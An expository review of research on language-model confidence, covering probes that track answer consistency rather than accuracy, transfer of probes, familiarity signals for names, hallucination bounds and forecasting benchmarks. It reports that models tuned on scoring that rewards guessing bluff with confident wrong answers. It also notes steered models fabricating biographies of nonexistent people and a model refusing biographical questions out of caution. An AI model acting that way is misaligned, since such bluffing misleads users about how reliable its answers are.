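Yax and colleagues used five dataset variants: medical exam questions with four options, academic questions with four or ten, and generated arithmetic problems with four or ten. They split each by topic, with about 90% of the questions for training. In medicine, for example, they trained on 18 subjects, such as surgery and pharmacology, and tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin. In arithmetic, they trained on eight neighbouring categories, including multiplication by two-digit numbers and addition of one-digit numbers, and tested on multiplication by a one-digit number. The arithmetic test questions were therefore much closer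 to their training questions than the medical ones were to theirs.

For each model, the researchers trained a small set of additional weights together with a probe, a simple classifier or regression that estimates a property from a network's activations. Before the model answered each question, the probe had to predict the unmodified model's accuracy on it.

Before training, the models wrote their confidence as a percentage, which had an average correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the test questions. After training, the average correlation for the probe's predictions was 0.73. The correlation rose for every model and dataset, though some of the gain may come from replacing written percentages with a probe.

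But the predictions did not follow accuracy in every case. One training run of Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, gave the following correlations between trained confidence and the two quantities.

| Test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, four options | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, four options | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, the model's confidence correlated more strongly with how consistently it would choose an option than with whether the option was right. The other models mostly showed the same pattern. Averaged over the ten models, the correlation with consistency was 0.12 higher than the correlation with accuracy on the medical and academic questions, but 0.27 lower on arithmetic.

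The arithmetic questions only partly explained the result, because the training set also mattered. When models were trained on arithmetic, their predictions tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on medical and academic questions. Training on medical or academic questions produced predictions that tracked consistency on every test, including the same arithmetic test.

Yax and colleagues then measured how far individual test questions were from the training data. They converted each question and its options into an embedding and took the average distance to the 100 nearest training questions. Confidence was closer to accuracy for questions near the training data and closer to consistency for those farther away. The correlation between distance and this shift was 0.49 over 38,581 test questions, each paired with all five training sets, after averaging over models and runs. Distance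 therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation in this shift.

The correlation with consistency peaked early in training. On the medical and academic datasets, the models learned their accuracy on individual training questions only later. By the end they had learned it almost perfectly, but this didn't carry over to the held-out topics.

Yax and colleagues compare accuracy tracking to the knowledge of an outside observer, who can learn from examples how well a model does on familiar kinds of question. Such knowledge can't fully explain the arithmetic result, because all the arithmetic test questions belong to one category, and knowing only the model's average performance on that category would give no correlation within the test. The trained network had to tell individual problems apart. It may have learned which operands cause trouble, or its additional weights may have learned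 to calculate the product and compare it with the options. The network can't calculate a medical fact it never learned, so arithmetic may differ from medicine in more than its distance from the training data.

### A wrong option chosen 95% of the time

Suppose a medical question has four options and the right one is C, but the model picks B with probability 0.95. The remaining 0.05 is spread evenly over the other three options, so the model's accuracy on this question is $0.05/3 \approx 0.017$. Its consistency is

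$$1 - \frac{-0.95 \ln 0.95 - 0.05 \ln(0.05/3)}{\ln 4} \approx 1 - \frac{0.253}{1.386} \approx 0.82$$

If the right option had been B, the accuracy would have been 0.95, but the consistency would still have been 0.82. A confidence score that depends only on consistency would therefore be the same in both cases.

Training makes this shared confidence high whenever consistent answers are usually right. Suppose the model answers 100 questions in this way and its most common answer is right on 85 of them. Its average accuracy is $0.85 \times 0.95 + 0.15 \times 0.017 \approx 0.81$, and predicting that average for every question gives the smallest squared error. The trained model would therefore report 81% confidence on all 100 questions, including the 15 on which it has less than a 2% chance of being right.

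A constant confidence equal to the average accuracy is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5, meaning it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Good calibration on a new topic can therefore hide a group of confident errors. If the model still reported 81% in an unfamiliar field where its favourite option was right on only 40 of 100 questions, its calibration would be poor as well.

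The same arithmetic explains why Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence never fell below 25% on the medical test, even though its accuracy did on many questions. With four options, a random guess has a 25% chance of being right. If the favourite option in the example were right on 25 of the 100 questions, the average accuracy would also be 25%. Confidence based on consistency should fall below that only if the favourite is right less often than a random guess. The plot of confidence against accuracy was therefore U-shaped, with high confidence on questions the model reliably got right and on many that it reliably got wrong.

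Drawing more answers doesn't solve the problem, because the share naming B would settle at 95%. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agreement among samples predicted a model's chance of answering each question correctly. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the Brier score on TriviaQA worsened from 0.127 with 5 samples to 0.141 with 20. The score improved with more samples for the two other models tested.

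### Whether consistent errors are detectable from inside

Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be undetectable from inside the model. A model has access to its own beliefs but not to the truth, and its training text contains falsehoods. If it holds a false belief as firmly as a true one, both may produce the same internal signal. Consistency would then be its best general estimate of correctness.

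They also note that in their experiments, tracking consistency transferred to new topics, while a true measure of accuracy did not. One might have expected the reverse, since consistency is a convenient shortcut. It is a less precise signal, but it is available for almost any question.

Yax and colleagues also tested whether the probe was picking up consistency from the output because it sat at the network's last layer, which directly determines the option probabilities. They retrained all the models with the probe halfway through the network. The average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but confidence on the medical questions still followed consistency (0.88) more closely than accuracy (0.76), which ruled out that explanation. On arithmetic, confidence no longer followed accuracy (0.86) more closely than consistency (0.88).

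However, other experiments suggest that "undetectable" is too strong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected wrong answers that a model repeated, with the same meaning, in all 15 further samples. They tested how well various scores separated these errors from right answers to trivia and science questions. For four models, a score based on disagreement among samples had AUROCs of only 0.36 to 0.54. Probes of the model's activations reached 0.75 to 0.86 when trained on the same dataset, and 0.69 to 0.79 when trained on the other one.

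The activations therefore contained some information about whether a consistent answer was wrong, even on a dataset the probe had not trained on. The probes did worse on consistent errors than on inconsistent ones, where they usually scored around 0.9. They also read the activations after the model had written its answer, while Yax and colleagues required a prediction beforehand. The network may have more to check once the answer is written.

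Tan and colleagues found a more useful signal in a second model. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Adding a probe of another model's activations raised the AUROCs on the dataset not used for training to between 0.79 and 0.88. This help matters because, across nine models from two families, consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly with size, while inconsistent errors became much rarer.

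*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on 11 models, using right and wrong answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. The probes separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97, far better than scores based on the models' outputs. They had no such advantage on standard questions. Because the researchers supplied the answers, the result shows that a model can represent a misconception as wrong, but not that the probe would catch the same misconception when the model itself produces it.

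Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, also found more confidence-related information in the activations than in either the option probabilities or the stated confidence. When they pushed the activations of Gemma 3 27B towards high confidence, the model abstained less often, and when they pushed them towards low confidence, it abstained more often. So models use an internal confidence, but it could still be high for a firmly held false belief.

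Yax and colleagues tested small models with compressed weights, used only multiple-choice questions, and allowed no reasoning before the answer, so their experiments can't show how general the limit is. A larger model that works through a problem might notice a contradiction that it would miss in a single pass over the question.

### Probes outside their training domain

Many probes also lose their calibration on new tasks, often because they carry over the success rate of their training questions. Yang and colleagues trained probes to predict a model's chance of answering a question correctly, measured over 100 sampled answers. These are the Brier scores for gpt-oss-20b on three datasets that differ greatly in difficulty.

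| Probe trained on | SimpleQA (4% right) | TriviaQA (65% right) | GSM8K (96% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.026 | 0.569 | 0.853 |
| TriviaQA | 0.089 | 0.103 | 0.027 |
| GSM8K | 0.863 | 0.257 | 0.029 |
| No training, random confidence | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.320 |

The probe trained on SimpleQA scored 0.853 on GSM8K, far worse than random numbers would have. A constant confidence of 4%, the model's success rate on SimpleQA, would have scored about 0.87, so the probe seems to have carried over little more than an expectation of failure. The two low scores in the last column are also less impressive than they look, because a constant confidence of 96% would have scored about 0.027 on GSM8K, as good as either of them.

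AUROC is unaffected by this kind of error and shows whether the ranking transfers. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on TriviaQA for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Like P(IK), the probes used only the question. They scored each question by where the model's activations fell on the line between the average activations for questions it answered correctly and the average for those it got wrong. These scores ranked questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals better than the models' stated confidence or classifiers that saw only the question's wording. The probes also worked on simple sums, but on GSM8K they stayed near chance no matter how much trivia they were trained on.

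Probes often transfer better between tasks of the same kind. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports that probes for predicting eventual success transferred in both directions between GSM8K and the much harder OlympiadBench. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes transferred within each of factual recall, logic and mathematics, but gave no stable benefit when moved from one area to another.

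But probes don't always transfer well between question sets, even when the subject matter is similar. When Cho and colleagues trained a probe on one question set and tested it on another, the AUROCs ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. Training on several sets together raised them to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-trained models with at least a billion parameters. Transfer also depends on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probes of a Llama model kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome when tested on a new dataset. Probes of Gemma and Qwen models did worse than that guess on average.

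Transfer between tasks can work in only one direction. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) describes probes that predict the outcome of a model's check on its own answer. A probe trained on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another had an AUROC of 0.934 on trivia, but a probe trained on trivia had an AUROC of only 0.587 on the sentence task.

Part of the difficulty may come from accidental cues. If right answers in the training set tend to be shorter, a probe can learn to detect length and then fail where that pattern is absent. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) removed such cues by adding the word "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers and training the probe to predict whether the added word was correct. Each kind of answer appeared equally often with the correct and the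 incorrect word, so length or style alone could not help.

With this method, probes trained on TriviaQA reached AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on a second set of questions and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects. They beat ordinary probes in five of six cross-dataset comparisons, although they also read the activations at a different word, which may account for some of the gain. A probe with an AUROC of 0.57 is a weak guide to which answers about obscure subjects are right. The three models had only 2 to 3 billion parameters.

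### CALIBER and confidence after reasoning

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, addressed a case that Yax and colleagues had excluded, in which the model reasons at length before answering. Their method asks for two confidences, $u$ before the reasoning and $v$ after the answer. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training favours the ones with higher rewards. Apart from a term for correct formatting, the reward for each attempt is

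$$R = c + \bigl[1 - (u - \hat{p})^2\bigr] + \bigl[1 - (v - c)^2\bigr]$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\hat{p}$ is the share of right answers among all attempts at the same question. Before reasoning, the model can't know how this particular attempt will turn out, so the target is its general success rate. Afterwards, it can take its own working into account. If the second confidence also had $\hat{p}$ as its target, the model would gain nothing by lowering $v$ when it noticed a mistake.

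Finlay and colleagues at Cohere Labs trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on about 30,000 mathematics problems. They then tested the second confidence on other subjects, including the difficult multiple-choice science questions in GPQA.

| Test questions | ECE before, 7B | ECE after, 7B | AUROC before, 7B | AUROC after, 7B | ECE before, 30B | ECE after, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
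| GPQA | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.585 | 0.248 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.763 | 0.809 | 0.298 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.592 | 0.669 | 0.887 | 0.399 |

Matching each confidence to its own target appears to contribute to these large reductions in error on subjects absent from the confidence training. When the researchers swapped the two targets, ECE rose on all three datasets for both models, for instance from 0.082 to 0.128 for the smaller model on TriviaQA. Swapping made almost no difference to the smaller model's ECE on the mathematics test, so the benefit of matching showed mainly on unfamiliar questions.

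Training sometimes lowered ECE without making the model better at spotting its errors. On GPQA, the smaller model's AUROC barely changed. Its Brier score after training was 0.246, worse than the 0.236 it would have scored by always stating a confidence of 38%, its accuracy. Training had mostly lowered its confidence to a more suitable level. On the same benchmark, the larger model did get better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones, and its AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.731.

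Both models still did poorly on SimpleQA. They answered only about 5% of its questions correctly, and even after training, the smaller model had an ECE of 0.296. Its Brier score was 0.163, while a constant confidence of 5% would have scored less than 0.05. But choosing that constant requires knowing in advance that the model fails on nearly all such questions.

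## Familiarity with named people and places

Before a model answers a question about an obscure person, its activations might already indicate that the name was rare or absent in its training data. Scores such as P(IK) can't isolate this, because researchers train them to predict whether the model will answer correctly, which also depends on how hard the question is. A familiarity signal is narrower, an activation pattern that differs between things that appeared often in training and things that appeared rarely or never. Names provide the best evidence for such signals, because researchers can invent names that probably appear in no corpus and can estimate how common real ones are.

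### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for a familiarity signal in two of Google's open Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the Wikidata database and had the models complete facts about each one. They labelled a name as known to a model if it got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the cases in between.

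Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

Here $b$ is a fixed vector and the directions $d_j$ are the features. On each token, most of the strengths $a_j(x)$ are zero, because training penalizes both reconstruction errors and the number of features in use. Many features respond to a recognizable property of the text, so researchers can examine them one at a time.

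For each of the four types of name, Ferrando and colleagues took the share of unknown names that activated a feature and subtracted the share of known names that did. They scored each feature by its lowest difference across the four types and selected the feature with the highest score. This ruled out features that responded only to one type, such as athletes. The same procedure in reverse gave a feature for known names. In the smaller model, the unknown-name feature was active on the invented player Wilson Brown, the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the altered song title "Turquoise Submarine". The known-name feature was active on LeBron James, San Francisco and "Yellow Submarine".

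These labels depend on whether the model could recall facts, so the features might reflect what the model knows about a name rather than whether the name appeared in its training data. A further test came closer to testing for exposure by using 283 titles of songs released after the training cutoff. The unknown-name features were active more often on these titles, and the known-name features less often. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data anyway, for example as ordinary phrases.

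### Familiarity and popularity

If the signal reflects exposure, it should be stronger for more popular names. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested this with 1,440 names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Of these, 1,200 belonged to real Polish people and places, in ten equal popularity bands based on a year of visits to their Polish Wikipedia pages. The other 240 were invented. Brzezinka gave twelve models a question in Polish about who or what each name was, and used probes to read their activations at the last token, before any answer. Each probe was trained to tell names in the three most popular bands from invented ones, then tested on whether its score rose with popularity among all the real names.

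In the seven models that specialize in Polish, the average correlation between score and popularity ranged from 0.28 to 0.57. In the five multilingual models, from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families, it was at most 0.11. Size didn't explain the difference, since the correlation was 0.11 even in the largest Qwen3 model, which has 14 billion parameters.

The most informative comparison is between two Polish PLLuM models and the existing models that their developers continued pretraining on Polish text. The correlation between the signal and Polish popularity rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one pair and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. The architecture stayed the same, so the additional Polish text is the most likely reason for the increase. The evidence is still limited, because the twelve models come from only four families and popularity was measured by page visits rather than by counts in the training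 data.

The probes also separated real names from invented ones, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 in the largest model of each family. But a classifier given only the letter sequences in the names reached 0.79, so part of this separation may come from the way invented names look. An earlier study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026), mostly avoids this problem by comparing 42 famous real athletes with 42 obscure ones, using four models from the Polish Bielik family. A measure of how strongly activation is concentrated in a few neurons separated the two groups with AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00. Comparing obscure real athletes with invented ones gave 0.70 to 0.82, though a pure familiarity signal should hardly distinguish these groups, since both are unfamiliar.

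### What happens when researchers change the signal

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Steering tests whether a model uses a direction by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs. Ferrando and colleagues did this with 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name feature at the end of the name and at the tokens that end the question made the smaller Gemma 2 model refuse almost every time. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly. In one case, it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss without steering.

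They also altered the network's weights so that no part of it could write to the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. This is stronger evidence than steering, because adding a large vector might produce refusals through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Because removing the direction reduced refusals, the model's ordinary refusals must depend on it at least partly. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando and colleagues found the features in models that had only been pretrained, but the same features affected refusals in the versions trained to follow instructions, so the later training apparently built on an existing signal.

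Some of the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, copy facts about a name to the place where the answer begins. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced that attention even when the name was well known, so the feature seems to influence whether the model retrieves facts as well as whether it refuses.

Brzezinka found similar effects in Gemma-4-12B, the only one of four models tested for refusals that refused. The direction was the difference between the average activations for famous athletes and for obscure or invented ones. Pushing activations towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate on famous names from 24% to 100%. Pushing them towards "familiar" lowered the rate on obscure and invented names from 73% to 0%, and the model then wrote fluent biographies of people who don't exist. Pushing along random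 directions of the same length never produced a refusal and often made the output nonsensical.

That experiment used only athletes' names, 42 in each group, and used the same names to calculate the direction and to test it. Brzezinka also changed the activations at every token, including those in the answer. The results show that the direction can control refusals, but not that it does so without intervention.

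Refusals are a poor measure of familiarity. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models each gave 1,600 answers without refusing, although a probe could detect familiarity from their activations. Gemma-4-12B refused in 52% to 64% of its answers about real people, depending on their profession, but in only 3% of its answers about cities. That gap looks more like caution about biographies than a difference in knowledge.

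### Recognizing a name and knowing a fact

A corpus can mention a footballer in thousands of match reports without giving a date of birth. The name is then very familiar to the model, but the model has had no chance to learn the date. Even when the corpus includes the date, the model can learn to recognize the name without learning the link to the date that it needs to answer correctly.

Brzezinka measured the gap in the Bielik models. The models answered a question about each of the 42 famous athletes five times, and another model graded the answers. The answers about an athlete counted as correct only if all five were right. Under the lenient grading, an answer had to get the person's identity and sport right and could not invent any important achievements, but it could omit information or be cut short by the length limit.

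| Bielik model | AUROC of probe, famous against invented athletes | Answered correctly, strict grading | Answered correctly, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The probe was almost perfect even for the smallest model, which answered correctly for few or none of the athletes. In a typical error, a model correctly identified the footballer Robert Lewandowski but credited him with a world championship he never won. The models refused only twice and hedged only once in 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes.

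Within the group of famous athletes, no measure reliably separated right answers from wrong ones. In the eight comparisons with enough right and wrong answers, the best probe's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93. Each value was the best result from many layers, and randomly shuffling the labels still gave values between 0.67 and 0.82. The probe score in the larger study also worked poorly as a confidence score. Its ECE for answer correctness was 0.41 to 0.64 across the four models tested. Rescaling reduced this to 0.06 or less, but giving every answer the same confidence could have done the same.

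Familiarity is still related to accuracy. For Bielik-11B, the share of correct answers rose from 6% in the least popular band to 68% in the most popular. In Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B, the two models for which Brzezinka reports the test, the score also helped predict errors after accounting for popularity and type of name.

Ferrando and colleagues looked separately for features that differed between right and wrong answers when the model didn't refuse. In an earlier Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the best feature distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.73. It also responded to text about undisclosed or unexplained matters, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. This suggests that the feature represents missing information in general, which is distinct from recognizing a name.

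### Judgments and counted exposure

When a developer publishes a model's training data, researchers can count how often a name appears in it. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train the open OLMo models. They asked the models which of two names was more popular and turned the answers into a ranking. For the 32-billion-parameter model, this ranking had an average correlation of 0.80 with these counts, slightly higher than its correlation of 0.76 with Wikipedia page visits.

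The 0.80 correlation overstates how finely the model tracks exposure, because the researchers kept only the 200 rarest and 200 most common names of each type from a larger sample. A ranking that perfectly separates two equal halves but is random within each already has a correlation of 0.75 with the true order. The model's correlation was 0.51 within the common names and 0.31 within the rare ones. The 0.31 is still well above the 0.10 for page visits, so the model's judgments contain some information about exposure even among rare names, but they distinguish rare names from common ones much better than they rank the rare ones.

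Exposure also seems to affect which version of a fact a model gives. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,094 questions about little-documented facts on which web sources disagree. One question is about Mother Teresa's date of birth, which some pages give as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. They tested 32 models without access to the sources. The best, Kimi K3, gave both accounts on 52.4% of questions and only one on 45.3%.

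The researchers estimated exposure by counting the documents that supported each account in a public web corpus. When more documents supported the less common account, models more often gave both. When more supported the dominant account, models had fewer complete failures but more often gave only one account. These findings are correlational, and the corpus was a substitute for the models' own training data. Leaving out an account also isn't always a mistake. For example, 27 August, sometimes given as Mother Teresa's date of birth, was the day of her baptism. But if one version appeared far more often than the other in a model's training data, the consistency of the model's output may reflect how often people repeated that version rather than how well established it is.

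Unfamiliar names can affect judgments about familiar ones. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, first recorded which true statements 21 models accepted. They then repeated the questions after a list of 100 statements about either fictional places, such as Bikini Bottom from a television cartoon, or places with newly invented names. The median model stopped accepting 27% of the true statements about city locations after the fictional list, and 51% to 53% after the invented ones. The researchers had no counts from the training data, so they inferred familiarity from how they had chosen the statements. The result is consistent with an effect of exposure, but strange names may also make the whole prompt look like a puzzle.

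### Errors on facts that the corpus doesn't repeat

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) connects how often facts appear in training data to a minimum rate of error. A "hallucination" is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. The paper adds questions and the answer "I don't know" to an argument that Kalai and Vempala first published in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

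The argument starts from an estimate developed by Alan Turing. Suppose a corpus contains ten statements of someone's birthday: five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about two obscure people. The chance that the next such statement is about someone not yet in the corpus is roughly the share of statements whose subject appears exactly once, here 2/10. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. If many subjects have appeared only once, there are probably many others that haven't appeared at all.

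Birthdays follow no pattern, so for a person whose birthday is missing from the corpus, a model can only guess among 365 dates. A pretrained model does guess, because it imitates text in which such sentences nearly always continue with a date. If the questions come from the same distribution as the training statements, then with at least 99% probability the error rate satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

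where $s$ is the singleton rate, $N$ the number of training statements, $E$ the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and $\delta$ a measure of miscalibration.

Suppose a corpus has 100 million birthday statements, 20 million of which are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then $s = 0.2$, and for a model with $\delta = 0$ the bound is

$$0.2 - 0.005 - 0.015 \approx 0.18$$

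The model must give a wrong date for at least 18% of such questions. With a million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to 0.118 and the bound falls to about 8%.

The bound concerns errors about people whose birthdays never appeared in the corpus. Even a model that memorized every statement in the corpus would make these errors. The singleton rate only estimates how often such people come up, so the bound doesn't mean that the model gets facts wrong if they appeared once.

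$\delta$ is also narrower than calibration in the usual sense. It takes all the answers to which the model gives a probability above $1/E$ and compares their total probability under the model with their total probability in the training distribution. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid errors but have a large $\delta$, because people rarely write that after "was born on". A model that spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates is calibrated in both senses, since it gives each date a probability of 0.3% and is right 0.3% of the time. Its errors are unavoidable, but sampling it repeatedly would expose them. When Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

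The theorem assumes that facts are random and independent of one another. Many real facts are partly predictable, and a model can do better on those. For example, a Polish surname suggests a Polish birthplace. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), contrasts one-off details with recurring patterns such as grammar, which don't produce unavoidable errors.

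Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further, and not for all language models, as some writers have concluded. Their counterexample is a system that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". They are right that this system never hallucinates, but it answers very little. They also cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or miss some valid output. Abstaining avoids errors by missing valid output, which is worthwhile only if the model abstains on the right questions.

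### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues' other argument explains why models still guess after further training. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know", so a model tuned for high scores should always guess. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

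They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, an answer is worth on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. The deduction is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points for 90%. At a threshold of 75%, a model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6.

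The rule works only if the model's estimate of $p$ is good. In the example with 150 questions, a model that is 80% confident on the 50 unfamiliar ones but right on 60% of them would answer all 50 and lose 30 points in total. The penalties remove the reward for bluffing, and training with them could also improve the estimates. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) recommends this kind of scoring under the name "behavioral calibration". However, similar rewards in CALIBER still left large errors on SimpleQA.

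The models that never refused in Brzezinka's study fit this account, since their activations contained a usable familiarity signal that their training hadn't taught them to act on. But the study didn't examine how developers graded those models, so it can't show that grading was the cause.

### Internal representations of surprise and entropy

Models also represent how unexpected the text they are reading is. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) grouped tokens by their surprisal and averaged the activations of Llama 3.1 70B in each group. The averages lay along a curve in order of surprisal, so the activations contained a measure of how far each token departed from the model's prediction. The researchers found similar curves for entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are.

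Steering the model's activations towards the averages for high surprise made its next-token probabilities more spread out, and steering them towards the averages for low surprise made the probabilities more concentrated. Steering towards the averages for high or low entropy had little effect. This suggests that the model made little use of its representation of entropy, even though a probe could read entropy from the activations.

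Like surprisal, this signal is measured against the model's own predictions, not the training corpus. When a model samples a token from its own probabilities, the expected surprisal equals the entropy of those probabilities, so its own output is on average no more surprising than predicted. In a comparison of five models trained to follow instructions, each had lower entropy when processing its own answers than when processing any other model's. The signal may therefore show nothing unusual when a model writes a sentence that appears nowhere in its training corpus.

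### New combinations of familiar names

Familiarity signals reflect the names in the input, not the relation between them or the answer. For example, a question about what Marie Curie said to Fryderyk Chopin when they met contains two of the best-known names in Polish history. The familiarity of those names does not indicate that the meeting is impossible, because Chopin died in 1849, 18 years before Curie was born.

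The unknown-name feature was active on "Turquoise Submarine", although both words are common, so the model can register some new combinations of familiar parts. But Brzezinka and Ferrando and colleagues tested one name at a time, so their experiments don't show whether a model registers that two well-known names have never appeared together. If it has no separate signal for pairs, a proof that joins two famous theorems for the first time will look as familiar to it as a textbook chapter about them, while a routine sentence about the birthplace of Wilson Brown, an invented person, will look unfamiliar because of the name.

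## Hard questions and questions about future events

A question can mention only familiar names and still have no answer in the training data, such as whether two well-known football clubs will draw next Saturday. Such questions test whether a model's confidence stays calibrated when it has to estimate an answer instead of recalling it.

### Keeping recall out of a test

One way to limit recall is to write new questions and keep them private, so that no model can have memorized them with their answers. But the facts behind the questions may still be in the training data.

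Expert-level questions require specialist knowledge or long reasoning, so they test models' confidence where accuracy is low. But the way researchers choose these questions can make a model look overconfident. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 80% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 80 right. If a test builder keeps only the 20 it missed, the model will be 80% confident on the new test and get everything wrong, although its calibration hasn't changed. The organizers of Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of expert-level questions, rejected questions that leading models of the time answered correctly. Some of the overconfidence those models showed on it may therefore come from this selection.

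Questions about events after the training cutoff prevent a model from answering by recalling the outcome. But even an ideal forecaster can't be sure who will win next month's election, so low accuracy on such questions doesn't by itself indicate a weak model. Researchers also need many outcomes to tell good forecasts from lucky ones.

### KalshiBench and the Brier skill score

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, December 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a test based on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people bet on events. The paper covers 300 yes-or-no questions that closed in October and November 2025, almost half of them about sports or politics. Five models received each question with the rules for settling it, wrote out their reasoning, answered "yes" or "no", and gave their confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes".

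A forecaster who knows only how often such events happen can already get a fair Brier score. The Brier skill score measures the improvement over that forecaster:

$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the base rate, the share of questions whose outcome was "yes", and the denominator is the Brier score from forecasting $\bar{y}$ on every question. Perfect forecasts have a skill score of 1, always forecasting the base rate gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative score.

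In KalshiBench, 121 of the 300 outcomes were "yes", so $\bar{y} \approx 0.403$ and the constant forecast scores $0.403 \times 0.597 \approx 0.2407$. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227. Its skill score is $1 - 0.227/0.2407 \approx 0.057$, so its squared error was about 6% lower than the constant forecast's. The comparison slightly favours the constant forecast, because it uses the base rate of these questions, which nobody knew in advance.

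| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier skill score | "No" answers | Forecasts of "yes" below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.120 | 0.227 | 0.057 | 191 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.284 | 0.339 | −0.407 | 204 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.297 | 0.346 | −0.437 | 228 | 117 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.298 | 0.347 | −0.446 | 211 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 0.395 | 0.433 | −0.799 | 231 | 1 |

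Nel concludes that all five models were overconfident and that only Claude Opus 4.5 did better than predicting the base rate. GPT-5.2, which used extended reasoning, had the largest expected calibration error, and Nel takes this as a sign that reasoning harms calibration.

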